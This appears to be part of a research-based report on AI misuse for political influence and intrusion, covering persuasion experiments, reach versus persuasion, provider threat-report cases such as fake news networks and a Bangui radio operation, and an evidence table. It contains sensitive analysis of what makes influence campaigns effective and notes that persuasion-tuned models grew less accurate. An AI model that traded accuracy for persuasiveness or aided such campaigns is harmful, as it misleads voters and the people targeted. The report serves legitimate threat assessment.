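After 2024, experiments moved from articles to conversations, in which the model can answer each person's objections. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 different models. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and better instructions did so by up to 27%. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

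*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) used a much more demanding baseline. The AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

The donations are stronger evidence than a change in stated opinion, since giving money costs the participant something. The result also answers the objection to the earlier work that matching mediocre propaganda is not much of an achievement. An assessor should therefore raise the performance estimate for conversations considerably. However, giving to a cause after one conversation is different from changing one's vote, and a campaign would first have to get people to talk to its system.

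### Why persuasive output can fail

The total effect of a campaign depends on two quantities that experiments usually separate:

people persuaded = people reached × share of them whose views change

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an excellent AI-written article changes the views of 19 in every 100 readers, but only 200 people read it, so it persuades 38. A dull radio bulletin that changes the views of one listener in 100 persuades 1,000 people if 100,000 hear it. An experiment recruits its own readers, so it can measure the share who are persuaded but not how many people the article would reach outside the experiment.

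The number of readers doesn't grow with the number of articles, so generating more material helps an influence campaign much less than it might seem to. New accounts have no followers, and new websites have no regular visitors. If a campaign publishes ten times as many articles but each gets a tenth as many readers, it reaches no more people than before.

Anthropic's September report describes a French digital advertising agency that used Claude to supply about 70 fake news websites, with 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 others to post comments. The operation published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and took different political sides for different audiences. Most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted little observable engagement from real people.

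Anthropic grades reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One covers material that stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories cover progressively wider exposure. The advertising agency's network reached Category Two because its articles appeared on several platforms but didn't spread beyond its own sites and accounts.

A much smaller operation reached Category Four. A Russian-speaking actor in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to prepare pro-Russian stories that a local radio station broadcast daily. Telegram channels and local news outlets spread them further. The station already had listeners, so the actor needed Claude only to help produce material for broadcast.

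The actor in the Bangui case also used Claude for work that a persuasion experiment would not test. It had Claude write employment contracts that required political loyalty, and score staff so that managers could decide whom to dismiss. An assessor who defined Y as "writing persuasive articles" would have missed this help in running the organisation.

Across its nine influence cases, Anthropic found that most content drew little or no genuine engagement, and that the widest reach came through state media. OpenAI similarly found in its threat reports that an account's popularity mattered more than the use of AI. Engagement was low partly because providers sometimes stop a campaign before it has had time to grow. The usual limits of provider reports also apply.

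### Whether the newer evidence changes the judgement

The results from 2026 change the judgement about influence, mainly for operations that don't need a mass audience. A conversation with one official, journalist or wealthy donor can matter, while a posted article needs thousands of readers to have an effect.

Anthropic found an operation that copied a real activist's account and used the copy to hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. Another operation had a model write testimony that somebody delivered at a session of the United Nations Human Rights Council. Both audiences were tiny by social media standards, so a scale based on reach would rank these cases low. The cases show that operators have begun to use AI on carefully chosen people, but not that those people changed their opinions. The Iranian conversations may have been meant to gather information.

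The strong experimental results for conversations also make an existing audience potentially more valuable. A broadcaster, a popular influencer or the owner of a widely used chatbot wouldn't have to attract strangers first. This suggests that the actor to expect is a person or organisation that people already listen to, rather than an unknown group with a thousand new accounts.

Anthropic reports that Russian state media used Claude to produce false claims about Moldova's president before the September 2025 vote, and that a pro-government operator in Kenya prepared posts in the names of invented citizens for the 2027 election. These cases show intent and preparation, but not an effect on voters. Measuring an effect would require data on who saw the material and how their views changed compared with similar people who didn't see it.

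The 2026 experiments therefore justify a higher estimate of how much AI can influence someone who is paying attention, but they give no reason to expect that thousands of automated accounts will get people's attention. An assessor should split Y into mass posting, supply of material to established media, and conversation with selected people, and estimate each separately.

### Both cases by stage

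| Misuse and stage | Finding | Strength of evidence | Revision made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion: plausibility | Mythos Preview finished a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version in 6 of 10 | Strong for weakly defended networks; weak for well-defended ones | From "has some of the skills" to "can complete a whole attack" |
| Intrusion: performance | Individual operators attacked dozens of organisations; some break-ins took only hours | Moderate for speed and scale; weak for uplift, because no case had a comparison group | Higher estimate for small groups and beginners |
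| Intrusion: observed use | A state-linked campaign in 2025, then spies, criminals and activists in 2026 | Strong that it happens; weak on how often | From closely supervised attacks to some designed to run unattended |
| Influence: plausibility | GPT-3 wrote propaganda nearly as persuasive as the originals | Strong | None needed; later models confirmed it |
| Influence: performance | AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers in conversation | Strong for willing participants; weak for votes and lasting opinions | Much higher estimate for conversations than for articles |
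| Influence: observed use | Many campaigns adopted AI, but most found little audience; state media reached the most people | Strong for adoption; moderate for low reach; weak for effects on opinion | Lower estimate for mass posting; established media and selected individuals added as separate misuses |
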